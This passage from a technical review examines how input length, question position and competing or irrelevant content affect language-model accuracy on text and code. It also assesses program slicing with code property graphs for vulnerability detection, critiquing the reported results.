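Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of position, but they moved the question instead of the evidence. They took 50 self-contained school mathematics problems and added 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens of other text to each. The problem came either last, just before the model's answer, or in the middle, with text on both sides. The table gives accuracy at 64,000 tokens when the other text consisted of similar problems with worked solutions.

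| Model | Problem at the end | Problem in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 94% | 0% |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90% | 56% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% | 98% |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% | 98% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 94% | 96% |

Four models lost between 32 and 94 points, and the other five stayed within six points of their score at the end. Each test had 50 problems, so chance could explain differences of a few points but not the largest drops. For some models, the loss grew as the input got longer. MiMo-v2-Flash lost 12 points at 8,000 tokens, 24 at 32,000 and 88 at 64,000.

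When the problem came last, accuracy was between 86% and 100% for every model at every length, so eight times as much text barely reduced it. Adding a copy of the problem at the end also restored accuracy to within four points of the normal level for all nine models at 8,000 tokens. At 64,000 tokens, it did so for two of the four models tested and left the other two 10 to 12 points short. A developer who pastes a long program into a prompt can easily put the question after the code or repeat it there.

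The models often failed by answering the wrong problem. Among the first five models, 76% of wrong answers from the middle position matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% from the end position, where small whole numbers often match by chance. When the surrounding problems were unanswered, all nine models lost accuracy, including DeepSeek-V3.2, which had lost none among solved problems. Zhang and colleagues accept that part of this effect may arise because a prompt with dozens of unanswered problems leaves some doubt about which one the model should answer.

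With neutral filler (encyclopedia articles and news), MiMo-v2-Flash's 88-point loss at 64,000 tokens disappeared. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, two others of the first five models, also stayed within four points at every length, but Qwen 2.5-7B still lost 30 at 64,000. Length and similar-looking content therefore combine to lower accuracy here, and separating their effects takes experiments that vary one while holding the other fixed.

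### Long inputs of source code

Results for ordinary text may not carry over to code. Among the 26 models in *ATLAS*, how well a model found passages in long conversations was almost unrelated to how well it did on long code tasks. The rank correlation was 0.07 for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, where 1 means two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated.

The code tasks in *ATLAS* come from *LongCodeBench* (2025), by Stefano Rando and colleagues. Some are multiple-choice questions about how a repository works, and others require a patch that fixes a software issue, with one attempt and no tools. They start at 32,000 tokens because a repository can't sensibly be cut down to fewer. For nearly all the models, accuracy fell less with length on code tasks than on tasks testing most other abilities. Huang and colleagues suggest that code tasks depend more on local structure, so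 distant text interferes less.

The test's design could also explain the small decline. Scores that start low have less room to fall, and GPT-5.2 averaged only 41.4 on code up to 128,000 tokens. On the multiple-choice part, guessing keeps scores from falling to zero. Each length has its own set of 147 to 213 tasks, so easier tasks at longer lengths could hide some of the harm from longer input. The small decline is therefore weak evidence that a model can safely read a whole repository.

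Writing the patches was very hard for the models of 2025. In *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026), the best closed model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 22% of the issues, and open models solved fewer than 10%. *LongCodeU* (Jia Li and colleagues, 2025), another benchmark, tests whether models can find and connect code across the files of a repository.

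In *RepoReasoner*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared prompts with up to 10,000 and 30,000 tokens of retrieved code. They took tests from 14 Python repositories, hid the expected result of a check, and asked models to predict it. In one example, the model has to follow several functions to work out that an array created by a climate-modelling library has dimensions (90, 180, 1). The researchers used a standard keyword search to rank the repository's other files by their resemblance to the test, then filled the prompt with the top results up to the limit. As a best case, they also supplied only files that the test used, within 10,000 tokens.

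| Model | 10,000 tokens, by search | 30,000 tokens, by search | 10,000 tokens, files the test used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 36.0% | 40.3% | 50.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 34.1% | 36.7% | 46.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 40.4% | 37.8% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 54.1% | 55.0% | 66.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.9% | 52.0% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.7% | 51.9% | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.5% | 58.3% | 69.1% |

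Tripling the input helped four models and hurt three. The largest gain was 4.3 points, for Qwen-2.5-14B, and the largest loss was 2.6 points, for Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B, a version of the same model trained on code. When Wang and colleagues changed the inputs and expected results in the tests, so that a model could not rely on having seen them in training, tripling the input still helped the same four models and hurt the same three.

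The longer input adds irrelevant code, but it may also include a needed file that the search ranked too low to fit in 10,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues think these needed files explain the gain for Qwen-2.5-14B. The scores measure only the net effect, so the irrelevant code may still have harmed a model that gained nothing.

Choosing the right files mattered much more than length. With a 10,000-token limit, every model scored 8.5 to 14.8 points higher with the files that the test used than with search results, and those files also beat 30,000 tokens of search results for every model. This supports careful selection, the idea behind slicing, but the files were identified by recording the test as it ran, and a tool that has to predict which code matters would not have that record. The files also had two advantages over the search results, since they included code that the search may have missed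 and left out code that the test never used.

Raju and colleagues tried a harder task, fixing real bugs, and reported much worse results. They took 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified, the set of GitHub issues that Belcak and colleagues used to test compaction. Each input was 64,000 tokens long and contained every file the correct fix changes, plus other code found by keyword search. The model had to write the whole patch in one response. Qwen3-Coder-30B resolved 7% of the issues and GPT-5-nano resolved none.

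GPT-5-nano resolved 31% of the same number of issues when it worked as an agent and had to find the files itself through a command line. Its conversations usually stayed below 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, and successful ones tended to be shorter than failed ones. Raju and colleagues conclude that agents succeed by dividing the work into short steps, and that current models cannot reason directly over 64,000 tokens.

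The two settings differ in much more than length, so the comparison can't support so strong a conclusion. An agent can run the code, read the error message and try again, or search for a particular function and read only that part. A model limited to a single response can do neither, and might have resolved far fewer issues than the agent even with a short input. The comparison also rests on GPT-5-nano alone, a small model far from the best of its time, because the researchers did not run Qwen3-Coder-30B as an agent.

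The required answer format made the single response harder still. Each change in a standard patch begins with a header such as `@@ -159,26 +159,37 @@`, which means that the change covers 26 lines of the old file, starting at line 159, and 37 lines of the new one. If those numbers don't match the text below them, the program that applies the patch may reject it, even if the change is sensible. Raju and colleagues found many patches with wrong line numbers and others that changed files that do not exist. A score of zero may therefore reflect miscounted lines as much as a poor understanding of the code. An agent can avoid the line-number problem by editing a file directly and letting a tool work out the numbers.

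It is also unclear whether long conversations cause failure. Difficult issues take more steps, so an agent's context may grow because the issue is hard, and Raju and colleagues say they could not separate this from harm done by the length itself. A fairer test would give GPT-5-nano the same issues with only the required files, keeping the single attempt and the patch format unchanged. Without such a run, there is no short-input score to compare with the 0% at 64,000 tokens.

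## Is the harm done by length or by competing content?

A longer input usually contains more passages that resemble the one the model needs, so either the length or those passages could cause the harm. The cause affects what a developer should cut. If it is length, deleting any irrelevant code helps. If it is competing content, thousands of lines of unrelated code may be harmless, while one outdated copy of the function the model needs may be harmful.

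### How near-copies take attention

Softmax gives a relevant token with score s* the weight

a* = exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + Σ exp(sⱼ))

where the sum runs over all the other tokens. Because the scores are exponents, a token that scores several points lower than the relevant one takes almost nothing from it, and a token that scores nearly as high takes almost an equal share. Suppose the relevant token scores 6.

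| Other tokens in the input | Attention mass on the relevant token |
|---|---|
| 1,000 filler tokens scoring −3 | 0.89 |
| The same 1,000 filler tokens, plus two near-copies scoring 5.5 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 filler tokens scoring −3 | 0.45 |

The relevant token contributes about 403 to the total, each near-copy about 245 and each filler token about 0.05. So one near-copy takes as much attention as some 4,900 filler tokens, or 490 lines of code at 10 tokens per line. Length still matters in this calculation, but much less per token than competing content.

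In a repository, the near-copies are old versions, backups and generated variants. Suppose the invoice program still contains last year's function, which took 10% off large orders, and a developer asks what discount customers get. The old line `total = total * 0.90` has the same wording and surrounding code as the current `total = total * 0.95`, so the two probably score alike. In a file of the same size that resizes images, every line would probably score low. Keyword search makes the problem worse, because the shared wording that might confuse a model also ranks the old function near the top. A slicer that starts from the function the program runs reaches the old one only if something calls it.

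Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Make Each Token Count*, a study of how to delete a model's stored vectors as it runs. Suppose U tokens are useful and D distractors each score within Δ of the best useful token. The distractors then receive at least x/(1 + x) of the attention, where x = (D/U) × exp(−Δ). With one useful token and two near-copies that score half a point lower, x is 1.21, so the distractors receive at least about 55%. As D grows with U and Δ fixed, the useful tokens' share shrinks towards zero.

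By their formula, removing 90% of the distractors' weight in the two-copy example would raise the useful token's share from 0.43 to 0.88. If there were several useful tokens with the same combined starting share, and the deletion also removed half of their weight, the remaining ones would still have a share of 0.79. So a high share of attention on the surviving code doesn't show that the deletion kept all the useful code. Bui and colleagues also warn that reducing the distractors' share does not guarantee better answers.

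Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, asked how far the relevant text must stand out as distractors multiply. They treat the distractors' scores as independent random draws from a bell curve with spread σ. The highest of N draws tends to rise as N grows, so the relevant text must outscore the average distractor by roughly σ√(2 log N). That margin rises only from about 3.0σ with 100 distractors to 4.3σ with 10,000. N counts only the text that seriously competes with the evidence, so it can stay small in a very long input. Real scores are neither independent nor exactly bell-shaped, and Ghaffari and colleagues present their theorem as a diagnostic, without claiming that it predicts any particular model's accuracy.

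### Kinds of irrelevant content

Irrelevant text can reduce accuracy even when it adds almost no length. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted one irrelevant sentence into each of 100 school mathematics problems. In one problem, Jeanne has 5 tickets and needs 13 for three fairground rides. The added sentence gives the distance her neighbour rides to the bus station. OpenAI's code-davinci-002, working step by step, solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones.

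Irrelevant sentences did more harm when they were on the problem's topic: accuracy was 63.1%, compared with 80.7% for off-topic sentences. Accuracy was also lower when the sentences mentioned a character from the problem (68.3%) than when they used new names (76.6%). A common error was to use the irrelevant number in the calculation. Telling the model it could ignore irrelevant information raised overall accuracy to 77.8%.

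Newer models cope with much more than those did. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tests open-weight models on a four-step deduction, with up to 128 irrelevant rules surrounding the four that matter. Most kept their accuracy with 32 irrelevant rules, and Qwen3.5-9B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus still scored 100% with 128. The exceptions follow no obvious pattern. DeepSeek-R1 14B, a reasoning model, fell to 65% with 64 irrelevant rules, while some models without reasoning training stayed reliable.

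"Irrelevant" covers several kinds of text, and some of them help. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts the text that can accompany a question into five kinds. Its example is the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is", and the table shows how placing a short text before it changes the model's score for "Berlin".

| Kind of text | Example | Change in score for "Berlin" |
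|---|---|---|
| Golden (contains the answer) | Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| Counterfactual (gives a rival answer) | The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |
| Related (same kind of fact, other subject) | The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Irrelevant (unrelated topic) | Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Random | Calculator. | −0.2 |

The sentence about France does not contain the answer, but it shows that the answer should be a city. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports the same benefit for Llama-3.1-8B. When the model was asked to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of", it favoured "love" and "football". With a sentence about Russia and Russian placed before the same prompt, it favoured words connected with Spanish.

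For a question about the invoice discount, the old function is counterfactual text and the image-resizing file is irrelevant. A credit-note function that applies discounts the same way would be related text. It might help a model by showing how the program handles money, but a slice on the invoice total would leave it out. None of these sources tested that case on code.

Ghaffari and colleagues compared four kinds of distractor while keeping the input fixed at 300 records and about 20,000 tokens. One record held the answer, and the others were unrelated text, records about a different attribute in the same domain, records in the same format about other people, or records about people with the same surname.

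| Distractors | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same domain, other attribute | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same format, other person | 88.9% | 96.7% | about 85% |
| Same surname | 100% | 98.3% | about 89% |

Records in the same format did the most harm, even though the names in them were almost completely different from the correct name. Ghaffari and colleagues suggest that a first name is enough to tell two people apart, whereas identical formats leave fewer cues to distinguish records. The closest parallel in software would be a set of functions generated from one template, such as one tax calculation per country. The evidence is thin, because only Claude's drop was statistically significant and the service running Gemma rejected 96% of the requests.

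### Hiding the filler from the model

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, make the strongest case that length itself is harmful. They put the facts of a problem first, then filler, then the question. To check that a model could find the facts, they separately asked it to copy them out. With essays as filler and 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B copied the facts and the question word for word for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, as well as it did on short inputs, but its accuracy in answering the problems fell by 24.2%.

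Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space, and accuracy still fell. They then masked the filler so the model could not attend to it. Only the position numbers remained, so the question appeared to come 30,000 tokens after the facts with nothing in between. The table gives accuracy without filler and the change with 30,000 masked tokens.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Change | Mistral 7B | Change |
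|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 3 of 50 listed variables | 97.0 | −50.0 | 66.0 | −34.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 | −19.6 | 64.5 | −15.1 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8 | −21.1 | 53.8 | −11.8 |
| Writing short functions (HumanEval) | 57.3 | −50.0 | 34.8 | −7.9 |

These losses are large, but one comparison should have raised doubts about the method. On the coding task, Llama lost 50 points with masked filler and only 19.4 with visible blank space. If masking only removed any remaining distraction, Llama should have lost fewer points than it did with blank space. The larger loss suggests that masking does some damage of its own.

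Larger commercial models lost less. With up to 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost at most 3.1 points on the coding task, and Gemini 2.0 lost 11.0 points at 7,500 tokens but only 1.8 at 30,000. Du and colleagues report identical figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the coding and variable tasks, so one row is probably an error and the results are hard to use. All these models are now old.

Du and colleagues also tried a remedy that resembles slicing. They asked the model to copy out the relevant facts, then started again with only those facts and the question. On school mathematics problems with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. The result shows that a short extract can help, but not whether length or distracting content caused the loss, because copying out the facts removes both.

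### Leaving neutral filler in view

A year later, Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, challenged that conclusion with a simpler task. Each input contains a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model must complete a sentence giving the river's code. Liu kept the input length and the statement's position fixed and changed only the surrounding text. The neutral text was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. The competing text was other statements in the same format, with subjects drawn at random from 51 nouns. In a third version, Liu masked neutral filler, as Du and colleagues had.

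The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. The last column shows how much the probability of the right code fell at 32,000 tokens when the neutral text was numbers.

| Text around the evidence | Accuracy | Probability of the right code |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, visible | 0.96–1.00 from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens | Almost unchanged |
| Neutral, masked | 0.93 at 8,000 tokens, 0.52 at 32,000 | Divided by about 3 |
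| Competing statements | 0.11–0.21 from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens | Divided by about 117 |

Masking the filler lowered the score by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while the same filler left visible did not lower it. Masking is a poor control for length because it leaves a large gap in the position numbers that does not occur in training, so the drop may come from the unusual input rather than from the distance. Blank space has a similar problem. On multiple-choice questions, the same model scored 59.1% with no filler. With 4,096 tokens of filler, it scored 57.5% when the filler was visible neutral text, 53.9% when it was masked text and 36.0% when it was visible blank space.

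Liu then measured how much attention the model placed on the evidence, or its attention mass. In 126,473 trials on five models, a measure based on attention mass explained 35–58% of the variation in loss, while length explained 2–8%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the attention mass fell to about 0.35, and then rose steeply. The model's answers got worse only after it lost about half of the attention it gave the evidence in a short input.

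Because Liu drew the nouns in this test at random, some of the added statements gave a different code for the river itself. A typical 32,000-token input contained about 50 of these contradictions. As Liu describes the task, nothing marks the original statement as the true one, so a person could not have picked the right code either. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 0.97–1.00 with no contradiction and 0.25–0.52 with at least one. Statements that shared only the format made almost no difference to the loss in accuracy in these short inputs. Their effect at greater lengths is unknown, because every input of 4,096 tokens or more contained a contradiction.

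Liu mainly measured the harm done by contradictory content. Old versions of a function create the same problem, but the calls in a repository usually show which version the program uses. A slicer traces those calls beforehand, which a model reading the whole repository has to do itself.

Liu acknowledges other limits of the study. It uses one artificial task, and the models tested on it have at most 3 billion parameters. Attention predicts accuracy, but Liu did not change the attention to test whether this affects accuracy.

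Liu's results also contradict those of Du and colleagues less than they appear to. Du and colleagues too found that models could locate and copy the facts in a long input, but they claimed that solving the problem then became harder. Liu's main task requires only locating a fact. The only comparison on a harder task, multiple-choice questions, stops at 4,096 tokens for visible neutral text, so it remained unclear whether readable but irrelevant text harms reasoning at greater lengths.

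### Varying length and competition separately

*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) examines both length and competing content in one experiment. It reports the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, a question-answering benchmark, for inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Some of the added passages were hard distractors, which compete with the evidence, and the rest were easy ones.

| Share of hard distractors | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
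|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 88.0% | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 88.0% | 80.0% | 77.5% | 72.5% |
| 20% | 85.0% | 79.5% | 76.5% | 70.5% |
| 40% | 79.5% | 75.0% | 73.5% | 66.0% |
| 80% | 78.0% | 71.5% | 73.0% | 62.5% |

When all the distractors were easy, making the input eight times as long lowered the score by 3 points. At 128,000 tokens, making a tenth of the distractors hard lowered it by 14.5 points, and raising the share of hard ones from 10% to 80% lowered it by only another 10. The first few hard distractors therefore do most of the harm, and a filter that removes most of them but leaves some may help less than expected.

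If the passages are of similar length, four of the inputs in the table contain about the same amount of hard distractor text. Accuracy was 78.0% at 16,000 tokens with 80% hard distractors, 75.0% at 32,000 with 40%, 76.5% at 64,000 with 20%, and 72.5% at 128,000 with 10%. Length by itself seems to lower accuracy by a few points here, and competition seems to lower it by several times as much. This fits Chroma's finding that distractors do more harm in longer inputs.

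The number of separate documents may also matter. *More Documents, Same Length* (2025) increased the number of documents while keeping the total length and the position of the evidence constant. Most models' performance fell by up to 20%, although Qwen2.5's did not change. If this holds for code, many small chunks from different files could be harder to use than the same number of tokens from a few files.

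### A few attention heads

Unrelated text can do some harm even when nothing in it competes with the answer. Kukreja and colleagues traced this effect inside five openly available models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They scored each attention head, one of a model's many parallel attention computations, highly if it both attended to the irrelevant text and contributed less than usual to the right answer.

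About ten heads per model, or 1% of the total, accounted for much of the problem. "Berlin" lost support mainly because these heads shifted part of their attention from the question to the irrelevant sentence, and so drew less from the words "capital" and "Germany". This is the loss of attention that the softmax formula describes. The heads also copied some of the irrelevant words forward, which made words like "computers" more likely in the answer.

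Kukreja and colleagues then stopped those heads from attending to the added text, so the heads attended to the question again. They tested the change on four tasks, including the mathematics problems that Shi and colleagues had altered. It recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant content, with a range of 48.5% to 63.3%. Disabling a larger set of 20 heads recovered only 30.5%, because some of the extra heads also attend to useful text.

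Using this method in practice requires access to the model's internals and someone to specify which tokens are context, and the method cannot judge which context is relevant. The researchers say they have not tested it on code. They also used base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, irrelevant text slightly lowered the score of the right answer in every model tested except the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Developers mostly use instruction-tuned models, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

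### Less checking before the answer

*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tests the effect of length without competing content, a test that had been missing from the dispute. It placed 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, fully visible to the model, before olympiad mathematics problems. The plays do not compete with a mathematics problem, and the models dismissed them as irrelevant in their reasoning.

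| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

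With Shakespeare's plays as filler, every model reasoned for less time and lost 2.5 to 9.8 points of accuracy. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced the plays with mathematical lemmas and their proofs, two of the models scored within half a point of their earlier results. The topic of the filler made little difference to those two, which supports Du and colleagues' view that length can harm reasoning by itself.

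The missing reasoning was mostly checking. On easier problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer after about 800 tokens without the irrelevant text and about 700 with it, but with the irrelevant text it stopped much sooner after that answer. To test whether the irrelevant text caused the early stop, the researchers took nearly finished reasoning, deleted the last 64 tokens and let the model continue. It finished within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases without irrelevant text and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of it.

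Longer reasoning did not fully restore the lost accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues trained a small model on problems with irrelevant text until its reasoning was almost as long with the text as without it. Its accuracy on problems with 32,000 irrelevant tokens was still 93.8%, compared with 96.1% on the problems alone.

Accuracy fell less on coding than on mathematics. On 1,055 programming problems from a benchmark called LiveCodeBench, a long irrelevant input lowered Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy from 87% to 85% and gpt-oss-120b's from 89% to 88%, although their reasoning became 24% and 33% shorter. These drops in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. An earlier, unrelated exchange in the same conversation lowered both models' accuracy by 6 points. The loss on mathematics was concentrated on medium and hard problems, so the coding problems may have been too easy for these models to need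 much checking. They were also self-contained puzzles that the models could easily tell apart from the filler, which is a different task from finding one function among thousands.

In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), models used more reasoning tokens and became less accurate as distractors more closely resembled the question. Making the distractors longer did not lengthen the output. The likely explanation is that models examine plausible distractors in detail, whereas they dismiss obviously irrelevant text quickly and then check their own work less, for reasons nobody has established.

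### An irrelevant snippet in Java and COBOL

Almost all of this evidence comes from prose, mathematics and artificial facts. Maharaj, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models in Long-Context Code Question Answering*, tested the effect on real programs. They wrote questions about large Java projects, including Elasticsearch and Kafka, and about COBOL business systems. In one test, they put the snippet containing the answer at the start, middle or end of a long stretch of unrelated code. In another, they kept the relevant code fixed and put an irrelevant snippet in each of those places.

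The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions with 64,000 tokens of code, averaged over the three positions.

| Model | Java, relevant snippet planted | Java, irrelevant snippet planted | COBOL, relevant snippet planted | COBOL, irrelevant snippet planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 84.5% | 81.0% | 78.5% | 74.1% |
| Mistral Medium | 84.2% | 81.3% | 81.5% | 76.3% |
| Granite 4 8B | 74.0% | 71.3% | 65.2% | 59.3% |
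| Qwen3 30B | 72.8% | 71.1% | 73.3% | 74.1% |
| Mistral Small | 71.3% | 73.1% | 67.4% | 63.0% |

The irrelevant snippet did little harm to most models. In Java, the changes ranged from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 1.8, and each of the 114 questions is worth almost one point. Losses in COBOL reached 5.9 points, but those scores move in steps of 2.2 points, which implies only 45 questions. The position of the snippet made little difference. In their summary, Maharaj and colleagues call the models brittle in the presence of irrelevant cues, which is a stronger description than these results support. Removing the multiple-choice options lowered scores far more. On Java questions without a planted snippet, Llama 3.1 405B fell from 82.5% to 47.4% at the same length when it had to write its own answer.

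The test was also mild. The researchers chose snippets that had nothing in common with the correct answer and added each one to tens of thousands of tokens of existing code. In the attention formula, such a snippet is a little more filler. They did not add an outdated copy of the code that answers the question, the kind of distractor that the formula predicts would do the most harm.

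## How is a slice computed, and does it improve vulnerability detection?

Studies of irrelevant code usually add it to a prompt and measure how much worse the output gets, but security researchers have built tools that remove it. A vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit, often involves only a few lines of code, in which the program takes in outside data, fails to check it properly and later misuses it. Those lines may be hundreds of lines apart or in different files, so a tool that collects them could greatly reduce the amount of code a model has to read.

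### The code property graph

Many slicers store a program's dependences in a code property graph, a structure that Fabian Yamaguchi and colleagues introduced in 2014. It joins three older graphs, and each records something different about line 8 of the invoice function, which tests whether the total exceeds 1,000:

- The *abstract syntax tree* records how the code nests. Line 9 is the body of the `if` on line 8.
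- The *control flow graph* records what can run next. Line 8 leads to line 9 or line 10.
- The *program dependence graph* records data and control dependences. Line 8 uses the `total` that line 6 sets, and it decides whether line 9 runs.

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Utilizing Precise and Complete Code Context to Guide LLM*, write the graph as G = (V, E, λ, μ), where V is the set of syntax-tree nodes and E is the set of edges from all three graphs. The function λ labels each edge with its type, and μ stores properties such as the file name and line number, which a tool can use to map nodes back to source lines.

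To compute a backward slice, the tool follows the dependence edges back from the criterion's node. It visits each node at most once, so the search is fast even on large graphs, but building the graph is slow.

The free tool Joern builds these graphs for C, Java, Python and other languages, and people search them with its query language, CPGQL. Several of the systems below rely on Joern, so they share its limitations.

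### LLMxCPG, step by step

The customer's complaint about the invoice pointed to a criterion, the variable `total`. Someone searching an unfamiliar program for flaws has no such pointer. Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues (2025), in *LLMxCPG*, which they presented at the USENIX Security conference, let a language model choose where to look. Their system works in four steps:

1. A model reads the code and writes CPGQL queries. The queries name a *source*, where risky data enters, and a *sink*, an operation that such data can break. Joern returns the paths between them.
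2. A fixed query adds every variable that appears on the same line as some part of a path.
3. A backward slice collects all the code that influences the path or those variables.
4. A second model reads the slice and classifies it as vulnerable or safe.

The second step adds variables because a path alone can omit code needed to recognize the vulnerability. In one example, a function compares two strings, `s1` and `s2`, by reading as many bytes from each as `s1` contains. If `s2` is shorter, the function reads past the end of `s2`. The path follows the length of `s1`, so without the added variables the slice would not show where `s2` comes from.

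The longest worked example is `dma_rx`, an 85-line function from a Linux driver for wireless cards. The system cuts it to 18 lines, and these four, slightly simplified, contain the flaw:

```
len = le16_to_cpu(rxhdr->frame_len);     // source
if (len > ring->rx_buffersize)
    goto drop;
skb_put(skb, len + ring->frameoffset);   // sink
```

The driver reads the length of an incoming frame and drops the frame if it is longer than the buffer, but the last line needs room for the length plus an offset. If the buffer holds 2,000 bytes and the offset is 30, a frame of 1,990 bytes passes the check but needs 2,020. The maintainers fixed the flaw by changing only the condition in the check, so slices of the old and new versions differ in that condition.

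The 18 lines are not a slice in Weiser's sense because they use `rxhdr` and `skb` without declaring them, so they could not run. They also keep a loop over `tmp` that does not affect the amount passed to `skb_put`.

General-purpose models write CPGQL badly because their training data contains little of it. Lekssays and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, training it further on examples of this one task. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the example queries and Joern ran them. When a query failed, Joern returned the error message and DeepSeek-V3 could try again, up to two more times. The fine-tuned model wrote valid queries for all 1,278 test samples, compared with 132 for DeepSeek-V3 and 19 for the original Qwen model.

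A valid query can still search for the wrong thing. Three security experts examined 50 queries, half of them from cases the system had classified correctly. Among the 25 misclassified cases, 40% of the queries targeted a different type of flaw from the real one, 32% targeted the right type but missed necessary context, and 28% were sound. In most of the misclassified cases, the second model never received the code it needed.

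Slicing removed 67.84% of the code in PrimeVul and 70.22% in SVEN, two collections of real functions, and 78.70% in FormAI, a collection of synthetic programs. In ReposVul, whose samples span several functions and average 659 lines per file, it removed 90.93%, which would leave about 60 lines of an average file.

The token limit still applies to this system because the query model takes the code as input before it has been shortened. Lekssays and colleagues fine-tuned that model with a limit of 32,000 tokens. When they collected vulnerabilities published in 2025, only 57 of the 81 suitable ones had files short enough to fit.

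### Slicing or fine-tuning?

The main result is an F1 score 15–40 percentage points higher than that of earlier detectors on SVEN, where half of the 518 functions are vulnerable. In the table, recall is the share of vulnerable functions that a system flagged, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct. The last row shows calculated scores for a detector that flags every function.

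| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulSim | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| VulBERTa-MLP | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| VulBERTa-CNN | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| ReGVD | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| LLMxCPG | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Flag every function | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

LLMxCPG beats the trivial detector by only four F1 points because it flagged about three quarters of the safe functions as vulnerable. Its 60% accuracy is a fairer summary and is still better than guessing. The F1 reported for the ReGVD baseline also looks wrong. ReGVD's precision and recall give an F1 of 0.49, so LLMxCPG's smallest gain over the baselines would be about 21 points instead of 15.

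LLMxCPG differs from the baselines in much more than its use of slices. VulSim and VulBERTa use small models with short context windows, while LLMxCPG's detector is a fine-tuned version of QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The table therefore can't show how much slicing contributed.

Lekssays and colleagues did run an ablation. They gave the same detector the full code instead of the slices.

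| Test set | Accuracy on slices | Accuracy on full code |
|---|---|---|
| FormAI | 81.5% | 67.6% |
| PrimeVul | 72.5% | 48.8% |
| SVEN | 60.2% | 50.8% |

On the two sets of real functions, the detector did no better than chance without slices. But it had been trained for the task only on slices, so it may have failed because full functions were unfamiliar, not because they contained too much code. A proper control would fine-tune another copy of QwQ on full functions and compare the two. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the gain came from slicing and how much from fine-tuning. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) notes that fine-tuning by itself can improve detection in specialised settings. Accuracy also depends on the base model, ranging from 59.1% to 72.5% on PrimeVul across four models fine-tuned for the same task.

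The detector also seems to have relied on names, which slicing preserves. When the researchers renamed function parameters to random tokens, recall on SVEN fell from 95% to 70%.

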